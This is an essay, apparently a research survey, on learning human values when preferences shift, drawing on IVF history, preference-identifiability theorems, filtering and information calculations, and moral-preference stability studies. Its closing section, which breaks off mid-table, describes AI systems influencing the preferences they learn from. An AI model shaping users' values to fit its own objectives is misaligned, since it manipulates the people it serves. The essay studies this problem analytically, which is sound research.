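The first birth after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, took place in 1978. People often cite IVF as an easy case of values adapting to technology. Swierstra describes technology enthusiasts who argue that innovations such as vaccination, trains and IVF always shock people at first and then become routine. He doesn't share their confidence that values will always adapt.

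Before the first IVF birth in 1978, a learner could have recorded that many people wanted children and held firm views about families, but it could not have learned from their choices whether they would accept IVF. Infertile couples who adopted or stayed childless had not turned IVF down, because it wasn't available. The woman who gave birth to a child had also always supplied the egg, so nobody had needed to decide whether the birth or the egg made her the mother. Pollsters could have asked about "test-tube babies", but the answers would have been reactions to an imagined procedure.

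Once IVF existed, couples could show that they wanted it by choosing it. Their choices were much better evidence about them than about everyone else. A couple who used IVF and a neighbour who was shocked by it might have agreed that having children was important but disagreed about how IVF affected it. Swierstra raises one such worry by asking whether there is a moral difference between "receiving" children and "taking" them.

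Hopster and colleagues trace the later changes through the concept of reproductive autonomy, which had already played a part in arguments over contraception and abortion. It gained importance in the 1990s, as assisted reproduction became established and scholars such as John Robertson defended it as a moral right. Several countries now protect it in law, including South Africa in its constitution, but people still dispute how far it extends.

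About 15 years therefore passed between the first IVF birth and a well-developed moral vocabulary. Public attitudes may have settled sooner or later than that, because a philosopher's book can appear long before or long after most people have made up their minds. Measuring how fast attitudes settled would require the same poll question asked before and after 1978, and Hopster and colleagues trace the concept and the law rather than opinion polls. People may have been shocked by IVF and then quickly got used to it, but this history is not enough to establish that.

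IVF also kept raising new questions, because doctors can test embryos for some serious conditions before placing them in the womb. Swierstra argues that this changes the position even of parents who refuse the test. People used to find ways to live with a child's disability as a matter of fate, but now others may ask the parents to justify not having tested. A learner that found wide approval of IVF for infertile couples and applied it to embryo selection would be treating a separate question as settled.

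### What these cases can't show

Nickel and colleagues chose their cases partly because sources were available and other scholars had already discussed them. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, another historical comparison, examines four episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a noteworthy part. These are reasonable ways to study how technology unsettles morality, but they can't show how often it does. Historians find fewer arguments about technologies that people adopted without much thought, or worried about and then forgot.

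Hindsight also makes the period of uncertainty look tidier than it was. Someone who knows about 1968 can read the previous 15 years as progress towards defining death as brain death. A learner in 1960 could not have known that this answer would be accepted, or that any answer would. *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (Nickel, 2020) uses Robert Baker's definition of moral disruption, in which innovations undermine established norms without clearly leading to new ones. Under that definition, a disruption may never end.

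A single adjustment time can also hide differences between groups. When home pregnancy tests appeared in the 1970s, many prospective parents welcomed them, while one medical practitioner called for legislation to restrict the "potentially dangerous" kits. In 1975, 15 years after American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill, many country music stations refused to play Loretta Lynn's song "The Pill", but it still became a top-five hit. A system that learned people's values from radio playlists would have reached a different conclusion from one that used record sales.

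While the ventilator was coming into use, doctors were also learning to transplant organs and interpret brain recordings. Together, these developments made the question of when a patient is dead more urgent. But the question concerned a limited number of patients, all in hospital, and the courts already trusted doctors to answer it. AI could raise many such questions at the same time, including some that no profession has the authority to answer.

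The historical timings aren't fixed limits either. The Harvard committee finished its work within a year once somebody asked it to decide, but it drew on more than a decade of experience with patients on ventilators. If doctors had needed an answer within five years of the first machines, they would have had to give it at about the time when Fisher had no words to describe his patients.

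## What can be inferred when preferences move

A learner that sees only people's behaviour has a problem that more observation can't solve. This is true even when people know exactly what they want, unlike the doctors who treated the first ventilator patients.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that produces the given behaviour whatever the person wants. Her behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any theory of what she wants.

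Shah gave the Future of Life Institute a smaller example. Someone offers him an apple or an orange, and he picks the apple. He may like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he may like oranges and have a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants. Watching him for fifty years would not show which is true, because both explanations predict that he picks the apple every time.

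Researchers call something identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner a full description of what a person would do in every situation in its model of the world. Even with this complete information about her behaviour, her reward function is not identifiable.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out the silly-sounding orange explanation either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out. Turning the apple explanation into the orange one takes only two minus signs, one to reverse what Shah wants and one to reverse how he chooses, so the two are about equally simple. An even simpler explanation may be that he wants nothing and just does what he does. Any explanation has to contain enough information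 to reproduce his behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that explanations people would find reasonable are more complex. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A good account of the participants' behaviour would have to separate this effect from what they really thought the goods were worth, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's results also depend on choosing a programming language that was not designed to favour the right answer.

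But people constantly work out what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, that they could not have got from observation alone. Shah thought the main one was that other people think much as we do. He is not good at dancing, but if he sees someone doing a lot of hip-hop, he concludes that they probably like it, because he does the things he likes. That assumption works less well between cultures. Shah has lived in both India and America, and had noticed that Americans often find it hard to understand how Indians see family expectations.

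A machine could make similar assumptions, such as that people choose well when the consequences are obvious and make more mistakes as a task gets harder. Shah had tried assumptions like these in simplified settings. They did somewhat better than assuming that people never make mistakes, but he didn't call the results great. The consequences are seldom obvious in unfamiliar situations, so such an assumption may be least useful in the parts of society that have changed the most.

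### When a choice changes

The problem gets worse when behaviour changes over time. Suppose that in March the woman who cycled to the more expensive supermarket every Saturday starts using the cheaper one. She may have stopped caring about whatever drew her to the other shop. She may care as much as ever, but have found out that both shops buy their eggs from the same farm. The expensive shop may have closed on Saturdays, or she may have been too tired to cycle further for a few weeks. If the expensive shop opens on Saturdays again in May, whether she goes back will depend on why she switched.

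*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, explains that choices are evidence of what people want only in combination with other facts. The learner has to know or assume what the options were, what would follow from each, what the person knew, and how random her choices are. If it leaves one of these out, it can learn a reward function that treats the effect of the missing fact as a preference. A learner that doesn't know about the shop's new opening hours might conclude that the woman no longer likes the shop.

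Economists have long studied this problem. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that, without further restrictions, choices can't jointly identify what people want, what they believe will happen, and how much they discount the future. A common restriction is "rational expectations", the assumption that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. This may be reasonable for someone choosing among routes she has driven to work for years, but it is much less safe for someone deciding whether to let a new AI system manage her savings.

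Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of behaviour with two equally good explanations. Someone who moves from place A to place B may like B or may dislike A. As long as A and B are the only places, both explanations predict the same behaviour. But if a third place opens, someone who merely dislikes A might be just as happy there, while someone who likes B will probably stay. More generally, Rawat and Rust describe how reward functions that explain present behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the consequences of people's actions change.

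Changed circumstances can also help a learner. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learner can identify a person's rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant, if it sees her act in two environments that work differently enough. The proof assumes a known model of how she chooses, so it doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty. It also assumes that she wants the same things in both environments. A learner that compared sexual behaviour before and after the contraceptive pill, and assumed that only the consequences of sex had changed, would probably have inferred the wrong rewards, because many people's attitudes changed too.

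Shehab and colleagues note that if a learner allows wants to change at any moment, the ambiguity can arise again at every step, and infinitely many sequences of wants fit the same behaviour. One of their remedies is to prefer the sequence with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, finding the longest stretch that one unchanging reward function could explain, then starts a new stretch and repeats this until it reaches the beginning. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. The result is probably a good guess for someone who changed her mind once, but if her tastes shifted a little every week, it could include a few sudden changes that never happened.

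### Tracking and forecasting

Suppose the learner has made whatever assumptions it needs, and the person has one definite preference that changes over time. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this case.

Let θ be how much a man cares about privacy, on a numerical scale. Between one observation and the next, θ moves up or down by a random amount with variance q. Each observation equals θ plus a random error with variance r. (Variance is the average squared error, so a variance of 9 means that errors are typically about 3.) The learner uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements. If the errors are bell-shaped and q and r are known, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

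Call the variance of the learner's error just after an observation P. Before the next observation θ moves again, and the variance grows to P + q. The new observation then reduces it to

(P + q) × r / (P + q + r)

After many rounds the growth and the reduction balance, so this expression equals P. Rearranging gives

P² + qP − qr = 0

For r = 1, this agrees with the settled value for the same model in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025). To predict θ ten steps ahead, the learner must add q ten times, because θ will move ten more times with no new observations to correct the estimate.

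| Movement per step (q) | Noise (r) | Error variance now (P) | Error variance ten steps ahead (P + 10q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 10.618 |
| 1 | 100 | 9.51 | 19.51 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 1,000.99 |

Fast change alone does not prevent a learner from estimating what someone wants now. In the last row, a typical step in the man's preference is ten times the size of a typical observation error, yet the learner still knows his present preference slightly better than a single observation would allow. P is always below r because the newest observation alone has an error variance of r, and the older ones reduce it further. The third row has the same movement as the second but much more noise, and the learner's uncertainty about the present preference is about 15 times as large.

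But old observations become less useful when preferences change quickly. With q and r both equal to 1, a learner that gave equal weight to the last 100 observations would have an error variance of about 33. Using only the latest observation would reduce the variance to 1. The filter avoids this problem by giving older observations less weight. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves that, in the settled case, the filter is equivalent to an average in which each observation's weight shrinks at a fixed rate as it ages. Observations at least five steps old make up about 61% of the estimate in the first row of the table and less than 1% in the second.

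Fast change also makes forecasts much less accurate. In the second row, the typical error is about 0.8 for the present and 3.3 for ten steps ahead. A learner that stopped collecting evidence ten steps ago would have the same error of about 3.3 when estimating what the man wants today. An assistant that orders this week's groceries only has to track its user's preferences, but engineers planning a railway that will open in ten years have to forecast what passengers will want. Christiano's ambitious learner is supposed to carry on without the person. If it is meant to serve what she would have come to want, it would have to forecast with no end date, and in this model the error variance of such a forecast grows without limit.

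Real preferences may not wander at random. If θ moves steadily in one direction, a learner can estimate the rate and make better forecasts, though an error of 0.3 per step in the rate adds up to an error of 3 after ten steps. The learner also has to estimate q and r, which it can partly do because noise tends to disappear at the next observation, while real movement lasts. *SpecKCast* (2026) describes a further check, which compares the filter's prediction errors with their expected size. But if society has just started to change faster, the learner will find this out only by making larger errors for a while.

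This filter would treat a distortion that lasts for months, such as the effect of a long-running news story, as a real change in preferences. The learner also cannot safely assume that noise is purely random, since *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) links instability in people's repeated moral choices to how hard they found the question.

### How much one choice is worth

People rarely report how much they care about something on a numerical scale. They choose between options, and each choice may contain very little information. As a second illustration, suppose the same man compares pairs of apps that differ only in privacy. Let d be the difference in privacy between the two apps, and β, as in the Boltzmann formula, how reliably he chooses. The probability that he picks the more private app is

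p = logistic(β × θ × d)

and the information that one comparison gives about θ is

β² × d² × p × (1 − p)

This quantity, called Fisher information, adds up over independent comparisons. The variance of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total, so a learner needs a total of about 100 to reach a standard error of 0.1.

Let θ = 1, d = 0.2 and β = 1. The man then picks the more private app 55% of the time, and each comparison gives about 0.0099 units of information, so the learner needs about 10,100 comparisons. Now suppose the apps are of an unfamiliar kind and he finds their privacy policies hard to follow, so β falls to 0.1. He then picks the more private app 50.5% of the time, and the learner needs about a million comparisons. A tenfold fall in reliability raises the number of comparisons needed about a hundredfold, because β is squared in the formula. This would be like raising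 r from 1 to 100 in the first calculation, the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

The learner also can't tell from these choices whether the man's values or his reliability changed. If he had kept his old reliability but come to care one-tenth as much about privacy, he would also pick the more private app 50.5% of the time. His choices depend only on the product of β and θ, so more comparisons would measure that product more precisely without separating the two. A learner that assumed constant reliability would infer that he cared one-tenth as much about privacy as before, when he might only be confused.

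Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for raters with limited attention and distinguishes two reasons raters may split evenly between two answers. The comparison may be "hard because close", meaning the answers are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", meaning one is much better but the difference is difficult to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle falsehood. Standard reward models treat both cases as a small difference in quality.

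Attention can also vary from one pair to another, and Xing shows that a reward model may then get the ranking wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. People pick A over each of the others 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 88% pick B. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons in total than A, and the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF ranks B first.

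Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A statistical test rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that one set of scores could have produced the votes. But the misfit was small, and Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could also have caused it.

Other kinds of evidence may distinguish between possibilities that choices alone cannot. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically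 how response times can supply the information missing from choices if people decide in a particular way. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds judgements of individual answers against fixed standards.

These methods help because they add assumptions as well as data. A learner that uses response times has to assume something about why people are slow. When people compare tilted bars, slowness is fairly good evidence that the bars are similar. Someone who takes a long time to decide whether a semi-sentient teddy bear may be thrown away may think the arguments are evenly balanced, or may never have thought about the question before.

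### Hard choices that help

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that some difficult choices are the most informative, so a learner should not avoid them. Its main example is a doctor in an emergency room deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every sensible doctor would treat the patients who were having heart attacks and nobody else. A learner could watch these doctors for years without finding out how they weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment.

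When the tests are inconclusive, doctors with different priorities act differently. In the model, a doctor treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least c, a threshold that depends on how bad she thinks each mistake is. If her threshold is 10%, she must consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while a threshold of 50% means she considers them equally bad.

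The learner looks for the probability at which the doctor's decisions switch. To find c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. Suppose the learner wants c to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1 and 74 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If no case is uncertain, no number of decisions is enough.

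This fits with the calculation about the apps, where the man's choices contained little information because the apps were nearly the same. A close choice is informative when two large considerations nearly balance. Suppose that one app is much more private (d = 2), but its higher price almost exactly cancels the benefit for him. He again picks each app about half the time. If β is 1 and the learner knows how much he minds the price, each comparison now gives a full unit of information about θ, so 100 comparisons give as much information as 10,100 comparisons of the nearly identical apps.

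Laidlaw and Russell's doctor doesn't have to be perfect. She might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, it needs no more decisions than it would from a perfect doctor. If it has to work out which measurements she ignores, it needs more, and the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that she makes the best decision she can within some limited set of rules, and their method would fail for a doctor who always did the opposite of what she wanted.

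They also assume that the learner knows the true probability behind each case, which they admit is rarely so in practice, and that the doctor minimizes her expected loss, which real people often don't. Her value of c has to stay the same throughout. Seventy-four decisions might take a busy doctor a few weeks, and her priorities probably won't change much in that time. A person who makes one such decision a year would need most of a lifetime, and their priorities may change over that period.

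With new technologies, the probabilities may be the hardest part. Doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had a heart attack, and hospitals have records of millions of earlier patients. Nobody has comparable records of whether semi-sentient bears suffer. If one owner refuses to throw her bear away and another throws hers away, the first may care more about suffering, or she may think the bear is more likely to suffer. A learner would have to know what each owner believed before it could learn anything about their values.

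### When there is nothing to measure

Each of these calculations assumes that a number, θ or c, describes what the person wants. If her values don't settle the question, there is no such number, but the formulas still return an estimate and a margin of error.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which trivial changes, such as the order of the questions, altered people's judgements of their own values. Suppose 70% of 10,000 people approve of making the teddy bears right after answering questions about pets, and 40% of another 10,000 approve right after questions about servants. Both percentages have a standard error of about half a point. Better polling could recover people's view if they already had a settled one, but if they had none, no order of questions is the undistorted one, and a larger sample wouldn't help us choose between 70%, 40% and the average of 55%.

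A learner that settled on 55% anyway might later appear to have been right. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice can change what people prefer, most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If the learner took 55% as approval and put the bears on sale, some buyers might come to think that making them was fine. The next poll could then show a clear majority in favour that did not exist when the learner made its estimate.

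## How stable measured preferences are

A learner can keep up with people more easily if their answers rarely change, or if most changes soon reverse. Researchers have measured both by asking the same people the same questions again, after gaps of a couple of days to a couple of years.

### Who should get the kidney?

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues invented pairs of kidney patients and asked people which of the two should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, such as how long the patient had waited, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. In one pair, Patient A had waited seven years and Patient B three. A was a normal weight and B was underweight, but B had two dependent children while A had none, and B's body was less likely to reject the kidney. The other four facts were the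 same.

Participants completed up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and judged 60 pairs in each. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in random order so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. They may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

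"Response stability" is how often a person gives their more common answer when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. Someone who chooses A five times out of six is 83% stable. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when one patient was better on seven of the eight facts.

These percentages understate how inconsistent people were. If someone gives their less usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would depart from their "usual" answer only about 34% of the time, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. On the hardest pairs, people's answers were therefore more than halfway from perfectly consistent to random.

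Other surveys have the same problem. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, gives a "flip rate" of 23% in its account of a paper by Libby Jenke and Gary King, which collected evidence from 59 surveys. If this means that 23% of answers change when people are asked a question again, it falls within the range for the kidney pairs, about 11% to 32%. The paper's title gives two possible explanations: "Respondents with Nonexistent Preferences or Researchers with Flawed Measures". A learner that gets inconsistent answers could likewise be dealing with underdefined values or measuring them badly.

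Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the kidney results. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller version with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, 52 people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in clear cases and 86–88% of the time in contested ones. They took longer when they departed from their usual answer, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. When asked to confirm each choice, they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases.

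People were least consistent when the two patients seemed almost equally deserving by their own standards. This is a problem for a learner, because close decisions are also the most informative, as with the emergency-room doctors. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients deserve the kidney equally can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing her mind.

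### Slips and changes of mind

To separate response noise from real changes in how people decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much each fact counted. They then compared the predictions of each person's models for 10,000 random pairs and corrected for chance agreement. If the models from two sessions agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their "model stability" is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

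Two models of the same person can disagree even if she never changes, because 60 answers is a small sample. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating people who followed one fixed rule without error. In their larger study, two models agreed about 89% of the time when they were of the same simulated person, 80% when they were of the same real person, and 73% when they were of different people. They took the gap between 89% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide. But models of someone who sometimes misapplied a fixed rule would also agree less than 89% of the time, so the gap is weaker evidence of change than it appears.

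Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | More alike | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important |
| Steadier | Less alike | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more facts |
| Less steady | More alike | 55 | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
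| Less steady | Less alike | 153 | Kept using many facts, but changed how much each one counted |

The people who came to rely on one fact may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have learned through practice what they cared about most. The 153 people in the last row may not have formed a view yet. They decided faster than the 55 above them, which suggests they thought less, but they may also have been judging each case afresh. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right for a given person, and so cannot show which of her answers an AI should follow.

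Asking people about their reasons may help. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) discussed with participants some comparisons that earlier work had found difficult and prone to unstable answers. But people's accounts of their own choices can be inaccurate. When Keswani and colleagues asked those who had finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them, the participants with the most stable choices gave some of the least accurate accounts. They had used only a few facts but said that more had mattered.

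AI models trained on the choices were also less accurate for people whose answers were less stable. The error rate of models built for one person at a time was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the last row than for the 147 in the first. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 percentage points, but this model made more errors than the individual models for every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that is effectively random.

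Models of the 153 people also became less accurate as their training data aged. Based on the fitted trend, the error rate of a model trained on someone's first session rose by about 4 percentage points over the next four sessions. The rise was also significant for models trained on the third or fourth session, but not for those trained on the second. The five sessions spanned a little over eight days on average, and over that time people's inconsistency reduced accuracy far more than the age of the data did.

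Nothing happened in those eight days that should have changed anyone's view of kidney patients, so the experiment gives a baseline for how much answers change on their own. It cannot show what AI does to moral preferences. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI adviser, and 30% of the staff's answers to hard cases are different the following week. Up to about 30% might have differed anyway, so the hospital would need a comparison group without the adviser to tell whether the AI caused the change. The hospital's staff might also be more consistent than these participants, who were members of the public judging imaginary patients.

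### Changes that last

New information and arguments can change people's answers for longer than a slip does. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* reports 18 experiments in which researchers tried to shift people's attitudes and later measured them again. After ten days, the effects were about half their original size. People's attitudes right after reading an argument may therefore be a poor guide to what they will think a month later.

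In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for changes that last for years in people's answers to 183 questions about politics, morals and everyday habits. They used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Three groups of people each answered the survey three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014.

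They compared two descriptions of what people do. Under "active updating", people revise their views and keep the new ones until something else changes them. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed tendency and their answers vary around it. The third interview helps to tell these apart. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they are settled, both earlier answers should be equally useful. The formula is

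expected third answer = α + φ × β × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × β × (first answer)

where β measures how predictable people's answers are overall and α is a constant. If both earlier answers are equally useful, φ is 0.5, and if only the more recent one matters, φ is 1. Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, there was no evidence of updating at all.

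One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of their underlying views had changed, about half (129) should have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because 147 people would also have repeated the new answer if 37 had changed their minds for good, still only 1.6% of the sample, and the other 220 had split evenly (37 + 110 = 147).

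Kiley and Vaisey estimated that, on most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and that the share was below 5% on every question. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a different method and treated each group of interviewees separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these sets, active updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every group on only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, whether they went to bars, and whether they kept a gun at home.

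Those three are about habits and possessions. A gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, and a person who starts going to a bar makes friends there who expect to see her again. A change in private opinion has less to sustain it. The clearest exception was gay rights, where all six questions in the earlier analysis showed some lasting change. Leading politicians were changing their positions at the time, and the issue was constantly in the news.

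Some apparent changes of mind came from changes in what people were judging. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all, but in one group a new president had taken office between the first two interviews. People may have kept the same standards and applied them to a different administration.

Some researchers doubt that lasting change is so rare. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six panels that ran for much longer, and argues that the earlier conclusion conflicts with growing evidence that people's values change after major life transitions. A four-year panel catches only a few people in the middle of such a transition. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, point out that the earlier methods could not tell whether many people had changed a little or a few people had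 changed a lot. The difference matters because a learner could correct for small, widespread changes by adjusting everyone's record slightly, but if only a few people had changed a lot, it would have to find the people whose records were badly wrong.

### People or generations

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few people supported one that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A country can change this much even if hardly anyone changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views grow up.

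Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. Suppose adulthood lasts 60 years, so roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year. If 80% of new adults approve of something that only 30% of the people they replace approved of, overall approval rises by about 0.8 percentage points a year. That is about 4 points over five years and 25 over thirty.

American opinion on marijuana and gay marriage changed a lot in recent decades. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their views on gay marriage, whereas opinion on marijuana had shifted mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. An assistant that had served the same woman for ten years could probably have kept its old record of her views on marijuana, but a system advising a legislature on public opinion would have needed new data, especially from people who had just become adults.

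Younger people changed more on some questions. Views on whether most people can be trusted, for example, showed lasting change only up to the age of 30. But older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form clear opinions on some of these subjects until they have to, later in life. If so, people can reach middle age without a settled answer even to a very old question.

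### Countries moving apart

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 values that every round had asked about. The largest changes concerned personal freedom and obedience. Differences between countries grew by 141% on how justifiable people considered homosexuality, and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

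In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first survey to 18% in the latest, or roughly half a percentage point a year. In Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. A learner that extrapolated the Australian trend to every country would have been wrong about both the direction and the speed of change in Pakistan. For the values that diverged most, the gaps between countries grew mainly in the earlier survey rounds and levelled off in the last three.

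The review *Cultures and Persons* describes a different analysis, which found that values favouring personal freedom over obedience had risen in almost all the nations sampled, and fastest in knowledge economies. Such uneven growth would also make countries' values diverge. But Jackson and Medvedev found that the values that had diverged most were stable on average across Asia and Africa. The disagreement may come partly from missing data, since the analysis in the review filled in some early periods by extrapolating each nation's later trend backwards. Because the World Values Survey interviews different people in each round, neither analysis can show how much of the change came from individuals and how much from new generations.

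### How much faster change would have to be

Suppose developers collect new data every six months, and consider their record of a question out of date once a fifth of people have lastingly changed their answer. Kiley and Vaisey's upper limit of 5% of people lastingly changing their answer in two years equals 1.25% in six months. For a record to go out of date before the next collection, change would have to be at least 16 times as fast as that, or 8 times as fast if the true number of lasting changes is twice their count. On a typical question, it would have to be at least 40 to 80 times as fast.

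Temporary variation is currently a bigger problem than lasting change. On the abortion question, about 220 of the 257 changed answers were probably temporary. A learner that treated every new answer as a new value would have been wrong about most of these people, and would have done better to average their old and new answers. Lasting change would have to be about six times as common to match temporary variation.

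These comparisons assume that Kiley and Vaisey's method can detect very fast change, but it could miss such change in two ways. If everyone's answers moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. This probably didn't hide much between 2006 and 2014, because Vaisey and Kiley found that a model with no shift in the average fitted 83% of their sets of answers acceptably. It is harder to rule out that some people sincerely adopt a new view every few months, since their answers in interviews two years apart would look random. The kidney experiments used much shorter gaps and found that agreement fell only slightly over time, but they covered a single topic for about a week.

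The surveys also cover fairly ordinary years. Vaisey and Kiley stress that a settled view can still change if circumstances do, and that the lasting changes they found seemed to follow major public events. Some of the largest were in Americans' confidence in banks and their expectations of finding a good job during the financial crisis. The American interviews ended in 2014 and Jackson and Medvedev's data in 2022, before AI chatbots came into wide use.

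Most of the survey questions were also about long-debated issues. By 2006 Americans had been arguing about abortion for decades, and most had probably met people on both sides. Their low rate of lasting change is good evidence that a learner could keep up with their views on abortion, but it is little evidence of how stable their first opinions on copied minds would be. Even in the kidney experiments, where people could easily imagine the patients' situation, they gave their less common answer up to a fifth of the time.

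## How AI changes the preferences it learns from

Survey researchers try not to influence the answers they get, but an AI system in daily use can hardly avoid influencing its users, because whatever it does for them also changes what they know, what they are used to and sometimes what they want. If developers then train the system on their choices and ratings, they are partly measuring the effects of its earlier behaviour.

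Suppose a music app plays a listener a lot of jazz in January because people with similar listening histories enjoyed it. By June she has learned to follow the solos and skips most other music. The developers retrain the app on June's data, and it plays her even more jazz. The data accurately reflects her current taste, but the developers can't tell from it what she would have liked in June if the app had played her folk songs. The app has helped create the taste it is learning, and this would be true even if it learned that taste perfectly.

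### A model in which people change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this loop mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a problem in reinforcement learning. In that model, a system finds itself in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. One reward function applies throughout. In their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's frame of mind, which can change. The model has five parts:

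M = {S, Θ, A, T, R_θ}

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of frames of mind the person could come to have, each written θ. T gives the probability of the next state and the next frame of mind, which depend on the present ones and on the AI's action x:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, x)

R_θ is the score a person in frame of mind θ gives to what happens. The AI's influence enters through T, because the person's next frame of mind can depend on what the AI does.

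The same person may now score the same event differently at different times, so telling the AI to get the best score no longer determines what it should do. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if none of the AI's possible ways of behaving is best from every frame of mind the person could reach.

An example with invented numbers is ambiguous in this sense. If the AI leaves a user alone, she keeps her present values and gets option a. If it influences her, her values change and she gets option b.

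| | Score by present values | Score by altered values |
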